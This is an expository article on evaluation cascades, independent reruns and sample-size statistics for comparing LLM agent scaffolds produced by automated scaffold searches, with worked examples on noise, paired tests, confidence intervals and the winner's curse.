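# Evaluation Cascades and Independent Reruns for Comparing LLM Agent Scaffolds on a Limited Budget

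## Agent scaffolds, noisy scores and staged testing

An evaluation cascade is a procedure for comparing many candidate programs when testing every one thoroughly would cost too much. Researchers run every candidate on a small test, then run those that do well on a larger one, and repeat until only a few remain. Researchers who build AI agents were using cascades by 2025, when language models could already write agent designs far faster than anyone could afford to test them. The same design often gets different scores when it is tested twice on the same questions, so researchers also use independent reruns. Before naming a winner, they test the leading designs again and set aside the scores that put those designs in the lead.

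### What a scaffold is

A large language model takes in text and returns text. To make it solve competition problems or repair software, developers wrap it in an ordinary program called a scaffold, which controls when to call the model, which tools the model can use (such as a search engine or a code runner), and how to combine the outputs into one answer. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) call much the same thing an "agent system" in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. The model's weights stay fixed, so two scaffolds around the same model differ only in their code and prompts.

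The simplest useful example is majority vote, in which the scaffold asks the model the same question k times and returns the most common answer. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) uses this as its hand-written reference scaffold, with five or ten calls per question and ties broken at random.

Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. With a majority vote over five answers, the scaffold is right about 68% of the time but costs five times as much to run. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers accuracy to 32%. Even at 68%, the scaffold fails on nearly a third of its attempts, and there is no way to know beforehand which ones.

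Other scaffolds are much more elaborate. Robeyns and colleagues start from one with file-editing tools, sub-agents for coding and for reasoning, and a supervising model that checks every thirty seconds whether the main agent is stuck.

### The search loop

People wrote the early scaffolds by hand. In a scaffold search, a language model writes them instead. The loop runs as follows.

1. A model, often called the meta-agent, proposes a new scaffold. In most systems its prompt includes earlier scaffolds and their scores.
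2. The search system runs the new scaffold on a selection set, the questions whose scores decide which scaffold survives.
3. It keeps the scaffold in an archive or discards it. Archived scaffolds become raw material for later proposals.
4. When the budget runs out, it returns one scaffold, usually the top scorer.
5. The researchers score that scaffold on a held-out set, questions that played no part in the selection.

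Robeyns and colleagues let the best agent so far write its successor, scoring agents half on benchmark performance and a quarter each on low cost and short running time. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, keep three question sets strictly separate, with 300 questions for search and selection, 150 for auxiliary checks and about 300 for the final test.

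This loop uses scores to make two decisions. During the search, they determine which scaffolds enter the archive and which ones the meta-agent builds on in its next proposals. At the end, they determine which scaffold the researchers keep. Luo and colleagues argue that these decisions need different evidence. Scores used during the search can be rough, as long as they are cheap to obtain and comparable across scaffolds. The final choice requires evidence that can distinguish between a few strong candidates whose performance may differ very little.

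One baseline from Gideoni and colleagues uses scores only to pick a winner, not to choose which scaffolds to build on. It repeatedly asks a model for a new scaffold, using the same prompt and giving no feedback. A search can't correct a mistake in the final pick, but it can still find a better scaffold after building on a mediocre parent for a few rounds.

### What the scoring costs

The natural unit of cost is the execution, which is one attempt by one scaffold at one question. Luo and colleagues call this an evaluation cell. They make 80 proposals in each search, so scoring all of them on all 300 search questions would take 24,000 executions. A single execution can involve several model calls and tool uses.

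Gideoni and colleagues estimate that scoring one scaffold costs roughly 1 to 10 dollars, depending on the model. They cite ADAS, an early scaffold search by Hu, Lu and Clune, in which a run of 30 generations cost 300 dollars. They estimate that the run scored about 50 scaffolds, or about 6 dollars each. Nearly all of the cost comes from scoring the scaffolds rather than having a model write them, so a search that tested each scaffold ten times as much would cost close to 3,000 dollars.

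Agents that repair software cost more. Robeyns and colleagues spent about $2 per benchmark problem, so one pass through a 50-question subset cost around $100. The full 15-iteration search cost about $7,000.

Researchers therefore limit the number of questions they use. Gideoni and colleagues report that selection sets typically hold about 100 questions, counting repeats. In their example, running each scaffold three times on a 30-question version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, gives 90 executions per scaffold.

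### Two kinds of noise

A run is one pass of a scaffold through a set of questions, with one execution per question. Scores vary between runs because the model chooses its words partly at random, and a different word early on can lead to a different answer. Luo and colleagues write the true score of a scaffold c on a set of N questions as

$$F(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[Y_{ci}],$$

where $Y_{ci}$ is the result of one execution on question i, between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over endless repetition. A single run replaces each of those averages with one draw. The resulting error is run noise. Question noise is the gap between F(c) on these N questions and the average on all the questions the scaffold might face. It comes from the choice of questions and would remain even if the scaffold ran forever.

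If a scaffold always solves 10 of 30 questions, never solves another 10, and solves each of the last 10 half the time, its true score on this set is 15 out of 30, or 50%. About two runs in three will give 14, 15 or 16 correct answers. The other third will score 43% or less, or 57% or more, even though the program hasn't changed.

Suppose a search produces fifty scaffolds that all behave exactly this way. The chance that at least one of them scores 60% or higher on its single run is about 94%. The search would return that one and report a ten-point gain that does not exist. The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the scaffold that received it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Gideoni and colleagues found that low-budget scoring had this effect in practice, and that the searches they tested returned scaffolds worse than a plain majority vote.

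The effective question count is the number of distinct questions multiplied by the number of runs, so 30 questions run 10 times count as 300. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an effective count of at least 300 for reporting a final result. However, 300 different questions run once carry much less question noise than 30 questions run 10 times, even though both count as 300.

An independent rerun is a new execution of the same scaffold on the same question that shares no outputs with earlier executions and was not used to select the scaffold. A researcher can easily break the last condition by rerunning five finalists and picking the best. Those reruns were then used for selection, so an unbiased score for the winner requires a new set.

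### New questions or old ones

In a cascade, a scaffold advances from one stage to the next based on its score. The designer must choose whether the next stage uses new questions or repeats the old ones. This choice affects how much luck from earlier stages carries over.

A scaffold with a true success rate of 40% might, by luck, get 30 of 60 questions right at the first stage, a score of 50%. If the second stage adds 140 new questions, it will solve 56 of them on average. Pooling the results from both stages then gives an expected score of 86 out of 200, or 43%, which reduces the overestimate from ten percentage points to three. Counting only the new questions would give an expected score of 40%.

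Rerunning the original 60 questions should bring the score back to about 40% if the model happened to produce good answers the first time, but the score will stay at about 50% if the questions happened to suit the scaffold. Repetition reduces run noise but not question noise. New questions reduce both, but they can run out, for example when an exam has only 30.

### Staged tests in four search systems

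Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe an optional "evaluation cascade" in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. The user supplies sets of test cases of increasing difficulty, and a new program reaches each set only after promising results on all the earlier ones. This is meant to prune weak candidates sooner and to catch faulty programs with a small trial before the main tests begin. It can save a lot of compute, since they consider it feasible to use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate one program. They add "hypothesis testing" in parentheses, but their description sets no error rate and does not mention noise.

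Noise hardly mattered for AlphaEvolve's best-known results. In its search for faster matrix multiplication, each evolved program ran from several random starting points, and its score combined the best algorithm found with the share of starts that reached it. One lucky start was enough, because an algorithm that multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications remains correct however many attempts failed before it. A lucky run doesn't help a scaffold in this way, because its users need it to succeed again on other questions.

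The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested each new version on 10 programming tasks to see whether it could still edit a codebase at all. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, versions that passed went on to 50 more tasks. Those that solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive went on to a further 140.

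All three motives appear in this design. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid the expense of the full benchmark, used the first stage to remove broken agents, and set the 40% threshold with the noise of preliminary runs in mind. The last stage was meant to assess an agent's true ability more accurately, but it added new tasks to the old results without rerunning any earlier ones. The 60 executions used to promote an agent therefore made up 30% of its score on 200 tasks, as in the worked example above.

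On the second benchmark, Polyglot, the search went no further than a smaller subset of 50 tasks, of which the best agent solved 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then tested that agent on the whole benchmark, where it solved 30.7%. The unmodified starting agent scored 14.0% on the subset and 14.2% on the whole benchmark. The subset was therefore no easier for the starting agent, so the selected agent's drop of about seven points looks like the winner's curse, though one search is not enough to tell how much of the drop came from chance and how much from code fitted to those 50 tasks. The improvement was still real, since the selected agent solved more than twice as many tasks as the starting agent on the whole benchmark.

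*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, July 2025) searches over the prompts inside a scaffold and leaves its control flow unchanged. It splits the available questions into a feedback set and a validation set. It runs a parent scaffold on a small batch from the feedback set, and a language model reads the transcripts and revises one prompt. GEPA then runs the revised scaffold, the child, on the same batch. *AdaGEPA* (2026), a later variant, specifies that the child goes on to the full validation set only if its average score on the batch is strictly higher than its parent's, so a tied child is rejected.

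Agrawal and colleagues use the gate to avoid fully validating every revision, so that they get as much as possible from a fixed number of executions. The gate is a weak filter for noise. Using the same questions for parent and child removes one source of error, but a child no better than its parent still passes whenever it scores higher on the batch by chance. The model also wrote the revision from this batch, which biases the comparison in the child's favour.

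GEPA guards against a lucky batch by using different questions in the next stage and not carrying the batch score forward. But validation took up most of the 1,839 to 7,051 executions per benchmark in the paper's experiments, and the paper suggests smaller or changing validation subsets as future work.

GEPA uses the validation set repeatedly, both to choose parents and to choose the winner. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) cites earlier work showing that repeated decisions based on one fixed set can inflate the apparent performance on it. It proposes drawing several revisions from several parents at once, so that the search adapts to the set less often. Agrawal and colleagues also report scores on a separate test set, which avoid this problem.

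The Huxley-Gödel Machine, first posted in October 2025, does not use fixed stages. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object that the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created, so an agent that has failed nine times in a row keeps using evaluations while a more promising older agent waits. At each step, their system either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on one more task. The rule for choosing between the two lets the number of agents grow more slowly than the number of tests.

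It chooses which agent to test using Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing trials among uncertain options. Each agent's successes and failures define a range of plausible success rates. The system draws one value at random from each agent's range and tests the agent with the highest draw. Agents that keep failing soon stop receiving tests, while agents with short records are still tested occasionally.

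The main aim is again to save computation, and Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified with 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. When choosing which agent to modify, their system pools each agent's results with those of all its descendants, partly because the larger sample gives a steadier estimate. It also allows for noise in the final ranking by using a chosen percentile of each agent's plausible success rates instead of its raw average.

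If that percentile is the 5th, an agent with 3 successes in 3 attempts gets a value of about 0.47 and an agent with 40 successes in 50 gets about 0.69, so the second agent ranks higher despite its lower success rate. This guards against choosing an agent based on too few attempts, but it doesn't replace a rerun, because the results that led to an agent being tested more also count in its final ranking.

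In 2026, Gideoni and colleagues proposed a cascade that shares its name with AlphaEvolve's but is mainly meant to check whether the top scorers' lead holds. It scores every scaffold on a small effective number of questions, then reruns the top scorers with more repetitions. They don't fix the number of stages, but they advise making the cascade stricter as the number of scaffolds grows, because each additional scaffold is another chance for a lucky score to come out on top.

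## How many questions and reruns a comparison needs

The last stage of a cascade has to distinguish between a few scaffolds that may all be good. The developer chooses Q, the number of distinct questions, and R, the number of times each scaffold runs on each question. Their product, the effective question count, determines the cost, but the precision of the comparison also depends on how the developer splits that product between questions and reruns.

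### The variance of a mean score

Let p be the chance that a scaffold solves a particular question on one attempt. The attempt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a question the scaffold solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% or 10% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Averaging over Q questions, each with R independent runs, divides the mean of these variances by QR. Run noise therefore adds E[p(1 − p)]/(QR) to the variance of the final score, where E is the average over questions.

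Question noise is the error in an average of Q values of p, so its variance is Var(p)/Q, where Var(p) measures how widely p varies from question to question. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{Q}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{QR}$$

Miller (2024) applied this textbook result to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. R appears only in the second term, so more reruns won't shrink the first.

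A developer can drop the first term if the claim concerns only these Q questions. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) lists several such cases, including a reported score on a published benchmark and an audit of a fixed bank of test items. Anyone repeating the test would use the same questions, so only run noise could change the result. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that few evaluations are like this, because people usually care about the ability behind a score rather than the particular questions. A developer choosing a scaffold for future work also cares about that ability, and so needs both terms.

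Suppose a scaffold solves half of all questions with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Its average accuracy is 50%, Var(p) is 0.16 and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.09. The table gives the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error) in percentage points.

| Design | Executions | Run noise | Question noise | Both, for a claim about new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, 1 run | 30 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
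| 30 questions, 10 runs | 300 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| 30 questions, 100 runs | 3,000 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 300 questions, 1 run | 300 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Running 30 questions 10 times and running 300 questions once both take 300 executions and have the same run noise. For a claim about new questions, the first design has more than twice the standard error of the second. Increasing the first design from 10 runs per question to 100 takes another 2,700 executions and lowers its standard error by 0.2 points.

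How much reruns help depends on the ratio of E[p(1 − p)] to Var(p). Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this ratio in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the error bars by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little run noise to average away. Each model wrote its program in a single turn and at a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A scaffold that makes many calls at a higher temperature could well have more run noise.

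Lowering the temperature is a poor way to make a test more precise. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it either always succeeds or always fails on each question. This removes the run noise but triples Var(p), the variance of the success probabilities across questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run stays the same, and reruns can no longer reduce it.

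New questions are the better purchase as long as they are cheap. If writing and checking a question costs $c_p$ and one execution costs $c_g$, the number of runs per question that gives the most precision for the money is

$$R^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\operatorname{Var}(p)}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

For the invented scaffold, three runs per question are justified if a question costs as much as 16 executions. Zhou and colleagues found that reruns became worthwhile on their benchmark once a question cost more than about 3.5 executions. They recommend two or three runs per question in a pilot regardless of this cost, because a single run can't separate run noise from question noise.

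### Comparing two scaffolds on the same questions

Questions that are hard for one scaffold tend to be hard for the other. In a paired comparison, the developer runs both scaffolds on the same questions and takes the difference between their scores on each one. A hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out.

With one run each, the difference on a question is 1 if only scaffold A solves it, −1 if only scaffold B does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. Questions with a difference of 0 don't help show which scaffold is better. If q is the share of questions on which the scaffolds differ and d is the true gap in accuracy, the squared difference averages q, and subtracting the square of the mean difference gives a variance of q − d² per question. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same expression for candidates in a self-improvement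 loop.

To plan the test, the developer sets two error rates. The significance level α is the chance of declaring a difference between equal scaffolds, and the power 1 − β is the chance of detecting a true gap of size d. At α = 5%, an observed gap counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a multiple written $z_{\alpha/2}$. For the observed gap to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, written $z_{\beta}$. Setting d equal to the sum of the two and solving for the number of questions n gives

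$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^{2}\,(q-d^{2})}{d^{2}}$$

Suppose two scaffolds differ on 20% of questions and the true gap is 5 points. The squared sum of the z values is 7.85 and (q − d²)/d² is 79, so the comparison needs about 620 questions. If the developer instead tested each scaffold on its own set of questions, with both near 50% accuracy, the variance would be 0.5 and each scaffold would need about 1,570 questions. The number of questions depends most on the gap. With the same q, a 10-point gap needs about 150 questions and a 2-point gap about 3,900.

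The value of q is harder to guess than the gap a developer cares about. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is now a model's overall accuracy. At 50% accuracy the variance is 0.25, which would raise the number of questions needed from 620 to about 780. The variance is lower when the two systems being compared are similar. Hu and Tang measured roughly 0.03 to 0.2 per question between an instruction and its rewrites, and at 0.03 about 95 questions would be enough for a 5-point gap. The cheapest way to estimate q is to look at earlier results for similar scaffolds.

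Pairing nearly always reduces the number of questions a comparison needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the paired and unpaired calculations on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired calculation required a median of 2.15 times fewer questions, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39 times. Pairing also means that a larger gap is not always stronger evidence than a smaller gap from a different pair. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, a gain of 3.0 points was stronger evidence than one of 3.5 points on the same number of questions, because the two versions behind the smaller gain disagreed much less often.

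Ranking many scaffolds takes even more questions. Ten scaffolds form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 45, which raises $z_{\alpha/2}$ from 1.96 to 3.26 and the number of questions needed from 620 to about 1,330. With that many questions, the chance of detecting a 5-point gap between any two scaffolds is still only 80%. If the ten scaffolds were spaced 5 points apart, the chance of detecting all nine gaps between neighbours would be about 13%, treating the nine tests as independent.

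A developer who only wants to show that one scaffold beats the other nine can correct for nine comparisons and use about 1,030 questions. The developer has to choose that scaffold before seeing these scores, because picking the scaffold with the best of many noisy scores inflates its lead.

### What reruns add to a paired comparison

Two scaffolds can get different results on a question because one is better at it or because one was lucky. If the invented scaffold with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 were compared with a copy of itself, the two would disagree on 18% of questions. This disagreement is all run noise, which reruns can average away.

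Miller's version of the sample-size formula separates the two causes:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^{2}\left(\omega^{2}+\dfrac{\sigma_A^{2}+\sigma_B^{2}}{R}\right)}{d^{2}}$$

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two success probabilities, and σ² is each scaffold's average p(1 − p). With R = 1, the large bracket equals q − d². In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten cuts the smallest gap detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller uses ω² = 1/9, but the stated correlation of 0.5 between the models gives 1/12, which changes the gaps to 12.9 and 6.8 points.

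Wang similarly found that, at ordinary temperatures, the run noise in a paired difference was usually larger than the question noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the question standard error was typically less than half the run standard error. It was about a sixth of the run standard error when two training runs from the same checkpoint were compared on SWE-bench Verified. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant with one run each, and by 2 to 4 points after averaging many runs.

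Reruns can help more in a paired comparison than Zhou and colleagues found, because they measured single scores, where differences in question difficulty cause most of the variation. Pairing removes most of that variation but leaves the run noise in place.

The smallest gap a small exam can detect depends on how alike the scaffolds are. The table below, also an illustration, assumes a paired variance of 0.2 and shows the smallest gap, in points, that a test detects with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

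| Question standard error as a share of run standard error, at one run each | 300 questions, 1 run | 30 questions, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7 | 17 |
| One half | 7 | 12 |
| One sixth | 7 | 8 |

If two scaffolds differ only in a line of their prompts, running 30 questions ten times each may be almost as useful as running 300 different questions once. Reruns are a much weaker substitute for new questions when the scaffolds work in quite different ways, because each will probably have its own strengths. Wang's figure of one sixth comes from models in training, so a developer should measure the ratio in a pilot before relying on that figure for scaffolds.

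### The 300-question minimum

Gideoni and colleagues recommend an effective count of at least 300 questions for final results, reached by running the 30 questions of one year's AIME 10 times. They call this "a sensible minimum for an expensive evaluation" and add that noisier datasets may need more. They also ask for 95% confidence intervals alongside the score.

To choose the number of runs, they drew 100 answers to each AIME 2025 question from a majority-vote scaffold with five calls and resampled them to see how much the overall score would vary. With ten runs per question, the standard deviation was still above 1 point. Reducing it to 0.5 points would take more than 60 runs, over 20 times as many as the three that scaffold searches had been using, so they chose ten as a compromise. Their figures imply an average p(1 − p) of about 0.045, and with that value the formula gives run noise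 of 1.2 points at ten runs.

The rule limits run noise. 300 executions keep the run standard error at or below 2.9 points for any scaffold on any questions, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. This is fairly good for claims about AIME 2025 itself. Two scaffolds as steady as the measured one would have a standard error of 1.7 points on their difference, which is small enough to detect a gap of about 5 points.

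Claims about competition problems in general are less certain, because all 300 executions use the same 30 problems. If we assume, for illustration, that the scaffold's accuracy is 30%, its question noise is 7.4 points, six times its run noise.

With 300 distinct questions run once each, the ceiling of 2.9 points covers both kinds of noise. But under the assumptions that gave 620 questions for a 5-point gap, the smallest paired gap that 300 questions can detect is about 7 points, and many claimed improvements are smaller than that. The rule is therefore a reasonable minimum for reporting how well one scaffold does, but showing that it beats a rival by 5 points takes about twice as many questions.

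A developer may not have enough questions to use the better design. An AIME year has only 30 questions, and a model may have seen earlier years' questions in training. Gideoni and colleagues note that the 2025 exam came out after their model's knowledge cutoff, which makes it a cleaner test than older exams. When a clean source is this small, a developer can rerun it and limit the claim to that exam, or add questions from another source and accept a slightly different test.

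### Confidence intervals with few questions

The calculations so far assume that errors are normally distributed. So does the usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which Miller recommended in 2024 based on the central limit theorem. Under that theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normal, but this isn't guaranteed for an average of only 30.

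Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the recommendation on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They accept that the normal interval works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that specialised benchmarks are often far smaller, and that alternatives just as easy to compute do better on small sets and no worse on large ones.

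The normal approximation fails most obviously near 0% and 100%. A scaffold that solves all 30 questions gets a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. One that solves 29 gets an interval from 90% to 103%.

The Wilson interval avoids both absurdities. For each possible true accuracy, it uses the noise that this accuracy would produce, and it keeps the accuracies under which the observed score would be unsurprising. For an observed score s on n questions, with z = 1.96, its ends are

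$$\frac{s+\dfrac{z^{2}}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n}+\dfrac{z^{2}}{4n^{2}}}}{1+\dfrac{z^{2}}{n}}$$

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100% for 30 successes in 30 attempts, and from 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. After S successes in n attempts, the accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 30 out of 30, it runs from 89% to 99.9%.

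Paired comparisons on small sets are harder. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the non-Bayesian methods they tried fell well short of their stated coverage. An exact version of McNemar's test does control false alarms. It uses only the questions where the two scaffolds' results differ, and calculates the probability of a split at least as lopsided, in either direction, if each of those questions were a coin toss. When they all favour the same scaffold, that probability is 6.3% for five questions and 3.1% for six, so significance at the 5% level takes at least six.

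*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to a test with 60 tasks, where six tasks is 10 points, so no smaller observed gap can reach significance. A change that truly fixed 5% of tasks and broke none would have been detected about 8% of the time, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks. The normal formula gives 149 here, which is slightly low but close enough to be a reasonable guide at that size. Detecting changes that break some tasks while fixing others takes far more tasks, which is why the earlier example came to 620.

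*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect limits on their authority, has 45 paired scenarios. The smallest gap it can detect between two agents is about 18 points if their results differ on 10 scenarios and 42 points if they differ on all 45. A developer who runs a 30-question exam once can hope to confirm only very large differences.

### Reruns and related questions counted as new ones

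Miller warned against pooling repeated runs of the same questions, because answers to the same question are not independent. Suppose a developer runs the invented scaffold with 50% accuracy 10 times on 30 questions. Entering all 300 results into one of these interval formulas gives a standard error of 2.9 points. The correct value is 7.5 points for a claim about new questions and 1.7 points for a claim about these 30.

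Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals on their programming problems were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. For GPT-4.1, which solved 60%, the pooled interval spanned 8.6 points, while the correct intervals spanned 18.2 for new problems and 4.1 for the fixed set. The pooled intervals used the Wilson formula, which improves on the normal approximation but doesn't account for dependence. In simulations, they contained the true accuracy on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard of 16 models were too close to rank.

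For a claim about new questions, the remedy is to treat each question as a single observation. The developer averages the runs on each question and computes the standard error from the spread of those averages. The developer can also bootstrap, drawing whole questions at random with replacement, recomputing the score and repeating this a few thousand times. Zhou and colleagues got close to 95% coverage this way with 99 problems. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small sets, so an interval from 30 questions probably understates the uncertainty somewhat.

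For a claim about the fixed set, the developer needs to account only for run noise. Its estimated variance is the average of $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ over the questions, multiplied by R/(R − 1) and divided by QR, where $\hat p_i$ is the observed success rate on question i. The factor R/(R − 1) corrects for the tendency of a few runs to understate how much a scaffold's results vary.

Pooling R runs per question understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Here ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same question, equal to Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]). For the invented scaffold, ρ is 0.64 and the design effect of ten runs is 6.76, so its 300 executions carry about as much information as 44 questions run once each.

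The same arithmetic applies to questions that differ in wording but share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, which generates many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing names and numbers in a template. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score about half the time. Expanding a 30-question exam to 300 by rewording each question would create much the same problem as rerunning the original 30.

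Questions from a common source are not always so alike. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu found a typical correlation of only about 0.03 between tasks from the same project. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were only as informative as about 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Qiu could predict this loss of information from the published results of ten other systems, usually to within 3% as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. A developer can make the same prediction before paying for any executions.

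## Choosing among many scaffolds in stages

The sample sizes above are for scaffolds that a developer picked before seeing their scores. A scaffold search picks the winner by its score, so that score tends to overstate how good the scaffold is (the winner's curse). Testing in stages reduces this problem, but each stage can also eliminate a good scaffold.

### How much the top score overstates

Decision analysts have the same problem when they estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the recommended project will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

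*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the top-scoring scaffold's score is, on average, at least as high as its true accuracy. Suppose scaffold A has the highest score and scaffold B is truly the best. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true accuracy is no higher than B's, so A's error (its score minus its true accuracy) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because B is the same scaffold however the scores turn out, so A's error averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require normal errors or independent scores.

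The size of the overstatement does depend on such details. If K equally good scaffolds have independent, normally distributed errors, the top score overstates that scaffold's true performance by $\kappa_K$ standard deviations of the noise on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. $\kappa_K$ is 0.85 for three scaffolds, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 3.04 for five hundred.

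Scaffolds usually differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang model this for language models that rewrite their own instructions. In the simplest version, the candidates' true accuracies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the true spread, and each score adds an independent error with standard deviation e. The share of a candidate's lead over the average that is real, on average, is the shrinkage factor

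$$h^{2}=\frac{s^{2}}{s^{2}+e^{2}}$$

The top score lies $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ above the average candidate. Multiplying by 1 − h² gives the part that is luck:

$$\text{overstatement}=\kappa_K\,\frac{e^{2}}{\sqrt{s^{2}+e^{2}}}$$

The table applies these formulas to fifty scaffolds with noise of 2.2 points.

| True spread (points) | Top score's lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
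| 0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 1.8 |

A developer can estimate the true spread by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores and taking the square root. If fifty scores have a standard deviation of 3.7 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2, the true spread is about 3 points and h² is about 0.64. A top score 8.4 points above the average then suggests a real lead of about 5.4 points. This is a simple case of the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommended. It lowers the estimate of the winner's lead but doesn't change which scaffold wins, because it multiplies every lead by the same factor.

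Hu and Tang checked the shrinkage factor by choosing the best rewrite on some questions and measuring its lead again on others. Across nine settings, the formula's predicted ratio of real to measured lead was off by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated the ratio where true effects had heavy tails, because a few disastrous rewrites increase the true spread without making the good ones easier to tell apart. A developer should therefore leave crashed or broken scaffolds out of the estimate.

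The optimizer's curse is also weaker when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the true values are equal, the top estimate is 0.85 noise standard deviations too high. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the overstatement falls to 0.54 and the truly best option wins 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original article gave overstatements of only 0.22 and 0.05 for these two spacings because of a simulation error.

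### Shared errors and acceptance rules

The formula assumes that each scaffold's score has independent random error, but some errors affect every candidate. Suppose a search compares each new scaffold with the current one, called the incumbent, on the same questions. If the incumbent scored low by chance, every candidate's gain looks too large by the same amount.

Hu and Tang therefore split the noise variance into a shared part and an individual part. Only the individual part belongs in the formula, because the shared part can't change which candidate scores highest and averages zero across fresh sets of questions. In their experiments, the individual part made up 44% to 60% of the total variance. Suppose four equally good candidates have noise of 4 points, half of whose variance is individual. The top-scoring candidate's reported gain will be about 2.9 points too high on average, compared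 with 4.1 if all the noise were individual. In any single round, the shared error can still shift every reported gain up or down.

The overstatement is worse among accepted candidates. Many searches keep a candidate only if it scores above the incumbent, which favours lucky scores even when there is just one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a candidate that truly lowers the score by e, where e is also the standard deviation of the noise. It passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.53e on average. If e is 3 points, such candidates would show an average gain of 1.6 points when accepted, despite making the scaffold 3 points worse. How often this happens depends on how many proposals are harmful.

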